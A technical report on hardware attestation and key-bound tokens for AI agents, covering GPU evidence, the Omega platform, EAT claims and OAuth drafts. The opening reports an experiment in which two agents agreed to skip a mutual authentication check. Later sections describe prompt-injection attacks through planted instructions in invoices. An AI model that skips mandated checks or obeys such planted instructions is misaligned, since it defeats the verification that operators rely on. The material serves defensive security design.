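Ordinary code that the language model can't change should do the hashing and refuse to start B if anything is missing. The model shouldn't decide what to record. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents were told to authenticate each other, but in one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction. The researchers who ran it think the model treated the policy as negotiable.

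The weights are a large file, so the software that loads the model can hash them first. It should also hash any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one task and can change its behaviour considerably. The TEE then protects the loaded copy from the host, provided the weights stay in protected memory, which for most models must include GPU memory.

### Evidence from the GPU

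The processor's launch measurements don't cover the GPU, so a confidential GPU must produce its own evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs do this. Like the main processor, each GPU derives its attestation key from a secret in the chip, which it combines with measurements of its firmware when it starts.

The GPU then signs a report that includes the verifier's nonce, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and it identifies the versions of the driver and startup firmware. The verifier takes these steps:

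1. It follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the report's signature and nonce.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions of the driver and firmware.
4. It compares them with the measurements in the report.

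A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware and settings. It doesn't identify the model, so measured software on the main processor has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU. The two chips also set up encryption keys to protect the weights and the invoice text in transit between them.

The verifier still needs to know that the two reports belong together, since an operator might pair B's processor report with a GPU report from another machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report with the processor as the trust anchor. Software inside the virtual machine can also tie the two reports together by putting a hash of the GPU's report in a free 64-byte field of the processor's report. The measured software must also have confirmed that the GPU report came from the GPU it is using.

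A large model may need several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that also encrypts the links between them. An Intel TDX report covers the virtual machine, and an NVIDIA report covers the GPU side.

A GPU with a favourable attestation report may still expose information to the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the driver's commands to an H100 were encrypted, but much of the information about them was not. The host could see the commands' status and possibly repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Parts of NVIDIA's software are closed-source, so the researchers couldn't determine how well it protects the programs and data that users send to the GPU.

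### Many agents in one virtual machine

Suppose the outside firm runs B, the agent that converts scans to text, and several hundred other agents. If each agent had its own confidential virtual machine, each machine would take about 18 seconds to start, and a SEV-SNP server could run only about 500 of them. Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and provides A with separate evidence about the agent that did its job. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP and the NVIDIA H100.

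SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels, and Omega's design uses three of them:

- A small trusted monitor has the highest privilege. It contains the virtual TPM and sets what the other levels may access.
- The platform and an orchestrator run below it. They start agents, carry all their messages and check what they do against a policy.
- The agents and the model run at the lowest level. Each agent has its own sandbox and can't reach the network or the disk except through the platform.

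#### Differential attestation

Hashing a model's weights for every small job would be wasteful. Omega takes one measurement of the parts that rarely change, keeps the results, and adds only measurements of anything new. The paper's term for this is differential attestation.

When the machine starts, the hardware measures the monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, the firmware loads the kernel that contains the platform, and the virtual TPM records both. Startup continues only if the firmware and kernel match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform then checks the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.

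The first time A uses Omega, A sends a nonce. Omega creates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a network that others can read. Omega then requests a processor report whose free field commits to the nonce, the new public key and the GPU's report. A verifies the two reports and the virtual TPM's measurements, then completes the exchange. From then on, A encrypts its requests with the shared secret and doesn't have to repeat this process.

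For each job, A sends the invoices, a policy and a new nonce. If this is B's first job, Omega fetches B's code, model, adapters and built-in policy, hashes them and stores the hashes. When B finishes, Omega hashes the input, A's policy and the result. It puts these hashes and the stored ones in a short report, which it returns with the result. A can then check which version of B, using which model, produced this result from these invoices.

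| What Omega attests | Average time over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The platform | 8.3 s |
| The model | 15.6 s |
| The agent | 1.6 s |
| One job's input and output | about 0.2 s |

If done one after another, these steps would take nearly 26 seconds for a first job. A later job with the same agent and model would need only the last 0.2 seconds, which matters to a delegator that hands out hundreds of short tasks.

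#### How well Omega works

Omega started a new agent in roughly a tenth of a second, about 181 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine, and used about a tenth of the memory. On WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, each turn was 5 to 20 percent faster than with separate confidential machines but on average 36 percent slower than with ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU. These comparisons leave out the time spent on measurement.

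Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They proved that if A accepts a job report, the result came from a genuine Omega machine, and an attacker who controls the network learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies the agents.

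The main weakness is that the prototype didn't yet have the privilege levels, and the researchers also tested it without the measured startup. They estimated from a separate experiment that switching levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time, which is probably close enough for the speed results. But no test has shown that a compromised agent couldn't reach its neighbours, and A would want that evidence before B shared a virtual machine with other companies' agents.

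Omega's policies are useful even apart from attestation. The orchestrator checks every tool call against written rules, such as one allowing an agent to request only one payment, and B can't change the rules because they are kept outside it. In tests of five kinds of attack by planted instructions, 90 to 100 percent of attempts succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. For altered money transfers, the policy depended on a user refusing to confirm. The researchers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so an attack they didn't anticipate might succeed. Policies did little to restore the agent's usefulness. With the largest model tested, the agent made the correct tool call for 99 percent of ordinary requests and 71 percent of requests with planted instructions, which rose to 81 percent with the policy on.

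### A draft token for describing an agent

A could receive evidence from many firms, so it helps if they all describe an agent in the same way. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a general format for this. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2024) was a draft of the format, which became the standard RFC 9711 in April 2025. An EAT is a signed list of claims about B, each with a name and a value, and it can contain further EATs about parts of the system. Unlike a delegation token, it doesn't give B permission to do anything.

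RFC 9711 defines no claims specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes 13, two of them only for telecom networks. Some of these claims describe things that no chip can observe, so a signature shows only who made them.

| Claim | What hardware can support | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights and architecture | Measured software computed this hash from the file it loaded | That the model behind the hash is a good one |
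| Hash of the policy on permitted inputs | B loaded this policy | Nothing more, if the measured code enforces it |
| List of software components | The hash of the list | That the list is complete |
| Permitted services and capabilities | The limits, if measured code enforces them | Otherwise, all of it |
| Data retention policy | That approved code has no function for keeping data | What happens to data after it leaves the TEE |
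| Model name and owner | Very little | The link between a name and a model or company |
| Training data, its region and its privacy setting | Nothing, since training happened earlier and elsewhere | All of it |

Messous and colleagues say that hardware should back the claims "where available" and that verifiers should also check them against trusted registries. In their layered design, the TEE reports the model's hash so that verifiers don't have to rely on the agent's own report. Each owner can sign for its own layer, and the AI operator signs the part about the agent. A should check where the operator's signing key is kept. The hardware evidence supports the claims if the key exists only inside the attested environment, but if B's operator keeps it on an office computer, A has only the operator's word for them, even though they are in a standard format.

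The proposed claims also leave out the system prompt and the full tool list, the layers that B's operator could change most easily. Messous and colleagues mention both as possible future additions.

The proposal has no official standing. Messous and colleagues submitted it as individuals, and no IETF working group had adopted it. Version 01, dated 23 February 2026, was set to expire on 27 August. A similar IETF proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) in Agentic AI*, is no longer active. A company that wants to use EATs for agents today would have to agree with its partners on the AI claims.

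### When the model is behind an outside API

If B uses an inference provider's model, it calls the model through an API, an interface between programs. B's evidence then covers nothing beyond the call, as in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, so it can't show which weights produced the answer. The provider might have substituted a cheaper model, or an intruder might have replaced the original, as at Prime Intellect.

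Messous and colleagues suggest that the token should then contain the model's name, which the verifier compares with a statement from the provider. Grigor and colleagues' sample identity document for a trading agent also names its model, as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". Both record which model B was supposed to use.

A customer can look for substitution by testing the API's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for customers who have a genuine copy of the model. They send each prompt to the API once and run it many times on their own copy, then score all the answers and see where the API's answer ranks among their own. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly, while a cluster at one end suggests a different model. The test uses ordinary-looking prompts, so a provider can't easily recognise it and switch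 back to the real model. The paper reports trials on compressed, retrained and jailbroken models as well as complete replacements.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that these statistical tests become much weaker if the provider swaps in a different model for only some requests. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word works better, but many providers don't reveal them and the method still isn't accurate enough. The paper concludes that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, and that TEEs are the strongest defense if providers adopt them. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, but customers of closed models can't do this because they don't have access to the model.

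If A considers the invoices sensitive, the practical options are for B to run a downloadable model inside its own attested environment or to use a provider that attests its servers. If B uses such a provider, B's measured code should check the provider's evidence before sending the first invoice. If neither option is possible, A has to trust the provider without attestation and should give B a token that reflects this.

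### Where reference values come from

A hash is only useful if A knows what it stands for. Most simply, the firm that wrote B can publish a list of correct measurements. But A has to trust that the published hash came from the source code that reviewers read. A dishonest firm could show reviewers clean code and publish the hash of different code.

Reproducible builds remove the need for that trust. A build turns source code into the program that a computer runs, and it is reproducible if the same source always produces the same bytes. A reviewer can then read the source, build it and compute the measurement independently. Only a few skilled reviewers need to do this, provided A trusts them to publish what they find.

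In practice, outsiders can rarely reproduce a program's measurement from its source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 programs that run in TEEs. Only 27 offered both their source code and something to compare a build with, either a reference measurement or a finished program. The researchers compiled 25 of these and reproduced the measurements of only ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. Most of the sample came from a list of open-source projects for Intel SGX, so the exact proportion may not apply to commercial agents, but projects for newer TEEs had the same problem. Only one of the 12 SGX developers the researchers interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

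Many of the causes are ordinary. A build may include the current time or the name of the developer's folder, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Each of these changes the hash without changing what the program does. Developers can fix them, but a single supplier that fails to do so can spoil the measurement of the whole system.

If a build can't be made reproducible, the firm could compile B inside a TEE, which then signs a statement linking the source to the finished program. Wilde and colleagues call this approach attestable builds. The firm can also record measurements in a public log, where it can add entries but not remove them. If A accepts only measurements that appear in the log, the firm can't secretly give A a special version of B, because everyone else can see the entry too. A log doesn't show that the code is safe, and it deters cheating only if someone reads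 it.

### Frequent updates

After even a corrected spelling mistake in a measured file, A's verifier will reject a perfectly honest B until A approves the new measurement.

How A stores its reference values affects how many it must maintain. Suppose A accepts three versions of the firmware, four of the kernel, five of the runtime and ten of the prompt. If one register accumulates all four measurements and A compares only the final value, A needs 3 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 600 reference values. If A uses the event log to check each component separately, it needs 3 + 4 + 5 + 10 = 22.

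Updates also affect running machines, because nothing can remove an old entry from a register. Yang and colleagues had this problem with short-lived groups of containers that share one virtual machine. Adding each group to a register would have made the log grow without limit, and a verifier would have needed the history of every past group. They instead record only the stable system software in the registers and include each group's identity in a hash in the report's free field, which the chip signs again for each request. Changing the system software still requires a restart.

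The same division would suit B. Its firmware, kernel and runtime can stay in the launch measurements and registers. Its prompt and tool list can go into a separate document, whose hash goes in the free field. The runtime must compute that hash itself from the files it is using.

This makes an update easier to measure but not easier to approve. If the outside firm changes B's prompt every day, someone has to read the new prompt each day before A accepts its hash. A could avoid this work by accepting any prompt the firm has signed, but it would then be trusting the firm's word again, at least for the prompt.

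## Issuing a token to an attested environment

Once A has approved B's measurements, it can require a matching report before the token is issued. But a favourable verdict applies to one machine, and anyone can copy the token to another, so A needs to make sure that only the program the verifier checked can use it. B usually creates a key pair and includes the public key in its evidence, and the token is tied to that key.

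### The exchange step by step

A's company runs an issuer, a server that creates tokens on A's behalf. The exchange for the invoice job goes like this:

1. A offers B the job and states the permission that goes with it, which is to read one supplier's invoices and pay out up to 500 euros.
2. B's runtime, the measured program that runs the agent, creates a new key pair inside the TEE. The private key stays there.
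3. The issuer sends B a nonce.
4. B's runtime hashes the nonce, the public key and the requested permission together. It then asks the processor for a report with this hash in the 64-byte field that software can fill in.
5. B sends the issuer the report, the event log, the public key and the requested permission. The issuer passes them to the verifier along with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the chip's signature and the measurements. It also recomputes the hash from step 4 and compares it with the one in the report. If everything matches, it signs an attestation result that includes B's public key.
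7. The issuer confirms that A authorised this permission, then creates a token containing a fingerprint of B's public key.
8. B sends the payment service a payment request, the token, and a proof of possession, which is a short message signed with B's private key. The service checks that the proof matches the key in the token and that the payment is within the limits.

The hash in step 4 is

user field = SHA-512(nonce || public key || permission)

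SHA-512's 64-byte output exactly fills the field. If A also wants the field to cover the GPU's report and B's prompt, B's runtime can add their hashes to the SHA-512 input. Joining values directly can be ambiguous, since "12" and "3" give the same string as "1" and "23", so B and the verifier should hash a small document in a fixed format. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) does this for signed records of what a user has authorised, by writing the fields as JSON in alphabetical order without spaces.

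The chip signs whatever hash the software supplies and can't check where the key came from. A therefore depends on the approved runtime to create the key itself and never export it. The runtime must also stop other programs in the virtual machine from requesting reports. Otherwise an instruction hidden in an invoice might cause the chip to sign a hash of an attacker's key.

### A sample token

With plain names where a real token would have web addresses, B's token might look like this once decoded:

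```
{
  "iss": "token issuer of A's company",
  "sub": "accounts agent A",
  "act": { "sub": "agent B, instance 4812" },
  "aud": ["invoice store", "payment service"],
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "jti": "7f3a0c51",
  "permission": {
    "supplier": "S-1042",
    "read": "invoices",
    "pay_up_to": 500,
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "runtime_tier": "hardware",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of B's public key" }
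}
```

The first four fields identify the issuer, the agent that delegated the job, the agent acting for it, and the services that may accept the token. The issue and expiry times are in seconds since 1970 and are 600 seconds apart, which gives B its 10 minutes. `jti` is a unique number for this token. `cnf`, short for confirmation, holds the fingerprint that the payment service compares with B's proof. `permission` and `runtime_tier` are names made up for this example. The other field names are standard. The issuer signs the whole token, so B's host can't change any of it.

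A payment service that compared each payment separately with the spending limit would approve two payments of 500 euros. *AIP* defines budgets in the Agent Identity Protocol as ceilings of this kind and leaves it to the software running the agents to add up their spending. B's host may control some of that software, so the payment service should keep its own total for each `jti`.

### What goes wrong without each step

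Suppose A leaves out one part of the exchange and keeps the rest.

| Missing part | Attack that succeeds |
|---|---|
| Creating the key inside the TEE | The host keeps a copy of the private key and uses the token from its own server. |
| The nonce | The host submits an old report and gets a token for an old key. This is useful if the host has since obtained that key, perhaps through a flaw in an earlier version of B. |
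| The public key in the hash | The host sends B's genuine report with the host's own public key, and receives a token it can use. |
| The permission in the hash | The host changes B's request on the way, for example from reading invoices to paying them. B then holds authority it didn't ask for, up to whatever the issuer allows. |
| Checking the chip's signature | The host writes its own report and doesn't need a TEE. |
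| Checking the measurements | The host runs an altered B in a genuine TEE. |
| Tying the token to B's key | Anyone who copies the token can spend the 500 euros. |
| Demanding proof of possession | Anyone who copies the token can spend the 500 euros, because nobody checks the key in it. |

Including the public key in the hash means an attacker gains much less from a relay attack. The host can still forward A's nonce to a genuine B, but the resulting token works only with B's key. The invoices remain at risk if the connection that carries them ends on the host's unprotected server. To protect them, A must also tie the evidence to the connection, or encrypt the invoices to a key that B's evidence covers.

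### Two routes for the evidence

In this exchange, B sends its evidence to the issuer, which forwards it to the verifier, as in the background-check model. Birkholz and colleagues note that the issuer can pass the evidence on unread, so it doesn't need to handle AMD and Intel reports differently. The issuer also chooses the nonce and gets a verdict on the machine's present state. But the evidence may reveal sensitive details about B's machine to the issuer, and the issuer can't create a token while the verifier is offline.

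Under the passport model, B shows the issuer a verdict it already holds, so the verifier can be offline at the time. Every client must be able to read the verdict, so Birkholz and colleagues consider a common format more important for verdicts than for evidence. The verdict must also contain B's public key, and B must prove possession of the private key when presenting it. Otherwise the host could show a copy of B's verdict on behalf of a different program.

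McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, points out that a fresh proof of possession shows recent possession of the key but doesn't show that the machine was checked recently, and that some verdicts last for hours or days. B's host could have changed something since the last check.

The background-check model suits the invoice job because A's company runs both the issuer and the verifier. The passport model would make more sense if B worked for hundreds of clients that all trusted the same verifier. In either case, the payment service receives neither the evidence nor the verdict. It only has to check the issuer's signature on the token and B's proof of possession, so it needs no TEE-specific logic.

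### Key-bound tokens in OAuth

OAuth has two published standards for tying a token to a key. In the first, DPoP, B signs a proof for each request. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and, when B presents a token to a service, a hash of that token. The service can also require a nonce. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which here includes the account number to pay. B's encrypted connection to the payment service therefore has to end inside the TEE. Otherwise the host could change the account number and the proof would still be valid.

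The second standard uses mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present certificates. The token contains a hash of B's certificate, and when B opens the connection, it proves that it holds the matching private key. *TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each use of a token to one connection, so that a thief can't replay it on another.

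Neither standard shows what kind of machine holds the key. A third document, *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), comes closer. B, the client, creates a key and sends it to a "client attester", along with evidence about its hardware and software if the attester requires it. The attester returns a signed statement containing B's public key, which B presents to the issuer with a proof of possession. Looker and colleagues compare this to the passport model, with the client attester as the verifier.

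Despite its name, the method doesn't require hardware evidence. Looker and colleagues leave the evidence, and how the attester checks it, outside their specification. The attester is normally the client's own back-end server, which in the example would belong to the outside firm. The firm would then be vouching for itself, and the issuer would have no more reason to believe it than before. Looker and colleagues say a server should rely on these statements only as far as it trusts the attester, so A should accept them only from its own verifier or an independent one.

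A should also require the draft's DPoP combined mode. In the ordinary mode, B proves possession of the attested key in one message and can use DPoP with a different key. If B's request passes through the host unencrypted, the host could add a DPoP proof made with its own key and get a token tied to that key. In combined mode, a single DPoP proof both shows possession of the attested key and ties the token to it, and the issuer rejects the request if the proof uses any other key.

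The draft lets each server set the maximum age of a statement. Its sample statement, which only illustrates the format, expires 24 years after issue. A server that accepted a statement with such a long lifetime would have very little information about the machine's current state.

### Workload identities from SPIFFE

Many companies already give their programs identities through SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Each organisation has a trust domain, which issues short-lived identity documents to the organisation's programs. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can use these documents to identify itself to an OAuth issuer, so nobody has to distribute passwords to it.

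Their draft covers three types of document:

- A JWT-SVID is a signed statement of the program's name. It isn't tied to a key, so anyone who copies it can present it to the intended issuer until it expires, which takes five minutes in the draft's example.
- An X.509-SVID is a certificate for use with mutual TLS, and a thief would also need its private key.
- A WIT-SVID contains the program's public key, and the program presents it with a proof of possession in the format that Looker and colleagues define.

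For the invoice job, B should use the certificate or the WIT-SVID. Both contain B's name but no measurement of B. How far A can trust the name depends on what the trust domain checked before issuing the document. SPIFFE systems can use hardware attestation for this check, which *AIP* counts as an advantage over its own protocol. But if the outside firm runs the trust domain and skips the check, A again has only the firm's word.

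The issuer should register B under its exact name. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also allow a wildcard, which accepts every program whose name begins with a given path. The wildcard is convenient for a firm that starts many copies of B, but the firm's other agents could also qualify if their names begin with that path.

### Releasing a secret after attestation

Some services accept only a password or a fixed API key, which A can't tie to B's key. A can still keep the secret in a key broker, a server that releases it only to machines that pass attestation.

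Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a broker. Confidential AI sells a version of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, that runs inside confidential virtual machines. In the paper's example, a company licenses an AI model to a customer but wants to stop the customer from copying the weights. The company sends the customer an encrypted disk and gives the decryption key to the broker, which also runs in a confidential virtual machine. The broker releases the key to the customer's server only if the server's evidence shows that it is running the approved program with the approved settings. The weights are then readable only in protected memory.

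Confidential AI found that programs in the same virtual machine would produce identical attestation evidence, so one could fetch another's secrets. A launch measurement covers the whole virtual machine, and Kubernetes may later start many programs in it. The company couldn't rely on Kubernetes' control software to tell them apart, because the host might control that software. It had to create a separate identity for each workload, which can go into the attestation report's free field. An outside firm that runs hundreds of agents in one virtual machine would face the same problem.

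The broker should encrypt the secret to a key in the evidence, since otherwise a host could relay B's evidence and collect the secret itself. Even then, a released secret is riskier than a token because the secret may work for years and give access to the whole account. If B leaks it, anyone can use it until A changes it at the service. A should release a fixed secret only when the service doesn't accept key-bound tokens.

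### Proposals written for agents

McGuinness's draft applies these OAuth methods to AI agents. A company that runs agents usually registers as a single OAuth client, so services can't distinguish one agent's requests from another's. The draft gives each running agent its own identifier, which stays the same if the agent changes keys. The statement sent to the issuer can also name the agent's model and include an Entity Attestation Token with evidence about the machine it runs on. The draft's definition of the field for this token doesn't require the token to include the agent's public key, so the issuer should require it.

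McGuinness distinguishes statements that a platform makes about its own agents from statements based on hardware evidence or made by an independent party, and forbids platforms from presenting the first kind as either of the others. The issuer keeps the raw evidence private but may pass on a rough grade, like `runtime_tier` in the sample token. If a client has registered for the scheme, the issuer must normally refuse any request for a new token that lacks a statement. Otherwise, B's host could avoid the check by leaving out the statement and getting an ordinary token.

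The draft's method can't detect every later change. If the outside firm switches B's model after the issuer has created the token, the token stays valid until it expires. A 10-minute token keeps this period short. The firm is supposed to obtain a new statement before requesting another token, but the issuer can't tell whether it has done so.

In Nelson's protocol, the user first signs a record of what an agent may do and what instructions its operator has given it. The signed record must appear in an append-only log before the agent starts. A TEE then hashes the model's name and version, the system prompt, the settings and the signed record, and checks the hash again just before the agent runs. Including the signed record ties the evidence to one permission, as step 4 does in the exchange above. However, the hash identifies the model by name and not by its weights, so on its own it would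 not reveal altered weights under an unchanged name. By default, the software runs in a test mode that signs with an ordinary software key, which provides no evidence of a TEE.

*A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026) states that a service should accept an agent only if its permission, proof of possession, connection, freshness checks and any attestation result all describe the same interaction. If the service checks each of these separately, an attacker can combine valid pieces from different jobs.

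Most of these documents are still drafts. An IETF draft expires after six months unless its authors submit a new version, and anyone can submit an individual draft. The table gives each document's status on 5 December 2026.

| Document | Status | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP and OAuth mutual TLS | Published standards (RFC 9449 and RFC 8705) | No expiry |
| Looker and colleagues | Working group draft, version 12. The group has agreed on it, and it awaits a write-up before further review. | 16 April 2027 |
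| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Working group draft, version 02 | 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, version 00 | 5 January 2027 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Individual draft, version 07 | 22 December 2026 |
| Nelson | Individual draft, version 05 | Expired on 4 November 2026 |

A company could build the whole exchange today with DPoP and its own verifier. It would have to agree with its partners on how to send the evidence and what to put in the 64-byte field, because no finished standard covers either.

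### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, deals with who authorised an agent and what it may do. *AIP* cites a scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers authenticated their callers. The protocol has two token formats. The compact format is an ordinary signed token for a single hand-over. The chained format uses Biscuit and grows by one signed block each time an agent delegates.

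For the invoice job, A's company would sign the first block, which sets the overall permission, budget and expiry time and limits how many times agents may delegate. A would add a block that names B, narrows the permission and gives a reason for the hand-over. When B finished, it could add a block with a hash of the result and the cost. That last block is only B's own account of its work until A or someone else checks and countersigns it.

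The protocol adds very little delay. Checking a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds with the Rust version and 0.189 milliseconds with the Python version. Each hand-over added 340 to 380 bytes to a chained token, and checking a token with five hand-overs took less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, so they leave out network delays.

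The security test consisted of six attacks, each repeated 100 times, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the attacks: using a tool outside the permission, presenting an expired token, signing with the wrong key, and altering the token. They did not stop an agent from delegating too many times or omitting the reason for a hand-over, because they have no rules about either. That part of the comparison therefore mainly shows that the new protocol enforces its own extra rules. Repeating the same attack 100 times also adds less assurance than trying 100 different attacks.

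All six attacks targeted the token rather than the machine that held it. The protocol doesn't attest B's machine, so B's host could still steal the private key or replace B, and the chain of signatures would remain valid. *AIP* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't protect against a stolen key or the misuse of permissions an agent really has. An attacker who captures a token can also replay it until it expires, unless the connection or a nonce prevents this.

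The protocol has another weakness in how it creates keys for short-lived agents. The delegating agent generates the sub-agent's key pair, so in the example B's private key would exist on A's machine before B had it. A would have to send the key to B, and B's host could copy it if it arrived outside the TEE.

This would be fairly easy to fix. A short-lived agent's identity in this protocol is its public key, so B could create the key pair inside its TEE and send A evidence that covers the public key. A would check the evidence before adding the block that names B. If the payment service also required proof of possession, the chained token could replace the sample token in the exchange above, and it would record who delegated to whom.

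### A capability-token proposal from Accenture Labs

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, September 2026) proposes a similar system. Its tokens are also signed, limited and traceable to the person who authorised the work. It identifies agents with decentralized identifiers, a web standard for names whose owners can prove control with a key. A service may ask an agent to sign a random string, which would stop a thief who had copied only the token.

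The two proposals differ most in how they handle prompt injection and cancelled permissions. Subramanian and Sengupta put an agent's keys in a "credential wallet", a separate program that signs things for the language model without showing it the keys. A hidden instruction can't make the model reveal a key it doesn't have access to, but it might still lead the model to request a harmful signature. Subramanian and Sengupta favour having services check online whether a token is still valid, so that it can be cancelled early, and accept the extra delay. The Agent Identity Protocol mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

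The Accenture proposal doesn't attest the machine either. Subramanian and Sengupta say only that hardware might "perhaps" back the wallet. On an ordinary server, the host could take the keys from the wallet's memory. Running the wallet as a separate measured program inside a TEE would protect the keys from the host and from B's own model.

In their example of planning a holiday, the user's main agent first gives its sub-agents tokens that can only reserve flights and hotel rooms. After the user approves the plan, the main agent cancels those tokens and issues new ones that can spend money. A could similarly give B a token that only reads invoices, review the payments B proposes, and then issue a second token for those exact amounts and accounts. If a host fed B a false notice about a supplier's bank account, A would then also have to accept the new account number before B could pay into it.

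## Stopping the replay of old evidence and old state

The nonce in the exchange above stops B's host from presenting an old report. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a pre-launch audit of WhatsApp's AI service, found that the server's attestation report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into the TEE once could save the report and the matching encryption keys, then run a fake server anywhere in the world indefinitely. The audit rated the problem as high-severity. Meta fixed it by adding to each report a random number that the client sends when it opens the connection. Sardar's *Attested TLS and Formalization* (2024) reported that Intel's RA-TLS, a widely used way to add attestation to encrypted connections, was also vulnerable to replay.

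### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes three ways for a verifier to judge the age of evidence. A machine can change immediately after it produces evidence, so all three only limit how out of date the evidence can be.

With a nonce, the verifier needs only its own clock. If it sends the nonce at noon and refuses replies that take more than 30 seconds, the chip must have signed any report it accepts within those 30 seconds. Each check requires an extra round trip, and the verifier has to store every nonce until B answers or the time runs out. At 200 requests a second, it stores up to 6,000 nonces. One server can easily do this, but in a large service with many servers, B's answer may not reach the one that sent the nonce.

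If the verifier loses its stored nonces, it remains safe, but it rejects some legitimate replies and B has to try again. Other designs let the sender choose a unique number, as B does in its DPoP proofs, and the receiver keeps a list of the numbers it has already received. If the receiver loses that list, or deletes entries early to save memory, it may accept an old message again. The receiver has to keep each number for as long as it would otherwise accept the message.

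Cached results can also defeat a nonce. Microsoft's *0009 rfc 9334 rats architecture alignment*, a design note for its agent toolkit, describes an option that forces a new check. Without it, an agent may receive the stored result of an earlier check.

With a timestamp, B's machine signs the current time along with its measurements, so it doesn't have to wait for a request. The verifier must be able to trust the clock, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and rely on an outside one that the host may control. The host could set the clock a day ahead, collect a report from the approved B, and present it the next day after installing an altered version of B.

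Clocks also drift without any tampering. Suppose A wants evidence no more than 60 seconds old, and B's clock may be up to 30 seconds fast or slow. A has to accept an apparent age of 90 seconds, or it will reject some evidence that is within the limit but looks older because B's clock is slow. But if B's clock is 30 seconds fast, evidence that is 120 seconds old will also pass.

With epoch identifiers, a separate server regularly broadcasts a new value, and B includes the latest one in its evidence. Neither B nor the verifier needs a trusted clock, and the verifier stores only a few recent values, however many machines it checks. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes formats for these values and calls the server the Epoch Bell.

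Because messages take time to arrive, a verifier usually accepts the previous value as well as the current one. If the value changes every minute, the verifier can accept evidence that is almost two minutes old. B's host could collect evidence from the approved B, install an altered version, and send the evidence before it expires. A shorter interval leaves less time for this but may cause the verifier to reject legitimate machines with slow connections.

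The whole system also depends on the Epoch Bell. Anyone who steals its signing key can issue values that look current. Even without the key, an attacker on the network can make a verifier accept old evidence as fresh by delaying new values.

*Epoch Markers* includes a compromise for large verifiers called an epoclet, which is a timestamp with an authentication code made with a key that all the verifier's servers share. Any server can check an epoclet that another issued, so the servers don't have to store nonces. Without a list of used epoclets, however, the verifier would accept the same one repeatedly until it expired.

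For the invoice job, A should use nonces, because A and B already exchange messages before each token and there are few enough jobs that storage isn't a problem. Nonces don't stop relay attacks, though, because those use current evidence.

### How long a bad machine keeps its authority

Let R be the number of seconds for which the issuer may reuse an attestation result, and T the lifetime of a token in seconds. Suppose B passes a check, and an intruder breaks into its virtual machine a moment later. The issuer can still rely on the old result until R seconds have passed, and a token that it issues at the last moment is valid for another T seconds. Unless someone revokes the token,

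longest exposure = R + T

With R = 300 and T = 600, the intruder can use B's authority for up to 900 seconds, although each token lasts only 600. If the issuer runs a new check for every token and T = 60, the limit is 60 seconds.

The table shows the number of checks for an agent that works continuously and holds one token at a time.

| Policy | R | T | Longest exposure | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
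| Reuse results, 10-minute tokens | 300 s | 600 s | 900 s | 6 |
| New check for each 10-minute token | 0 s | 600 s | 600 s | 6 |
| Reuse results, 1-minute tokens | 300 s | 60 s | 360 s | 12 |
| New check for each 1-minute token | 0 s | 60 s | 60 s | 60 |

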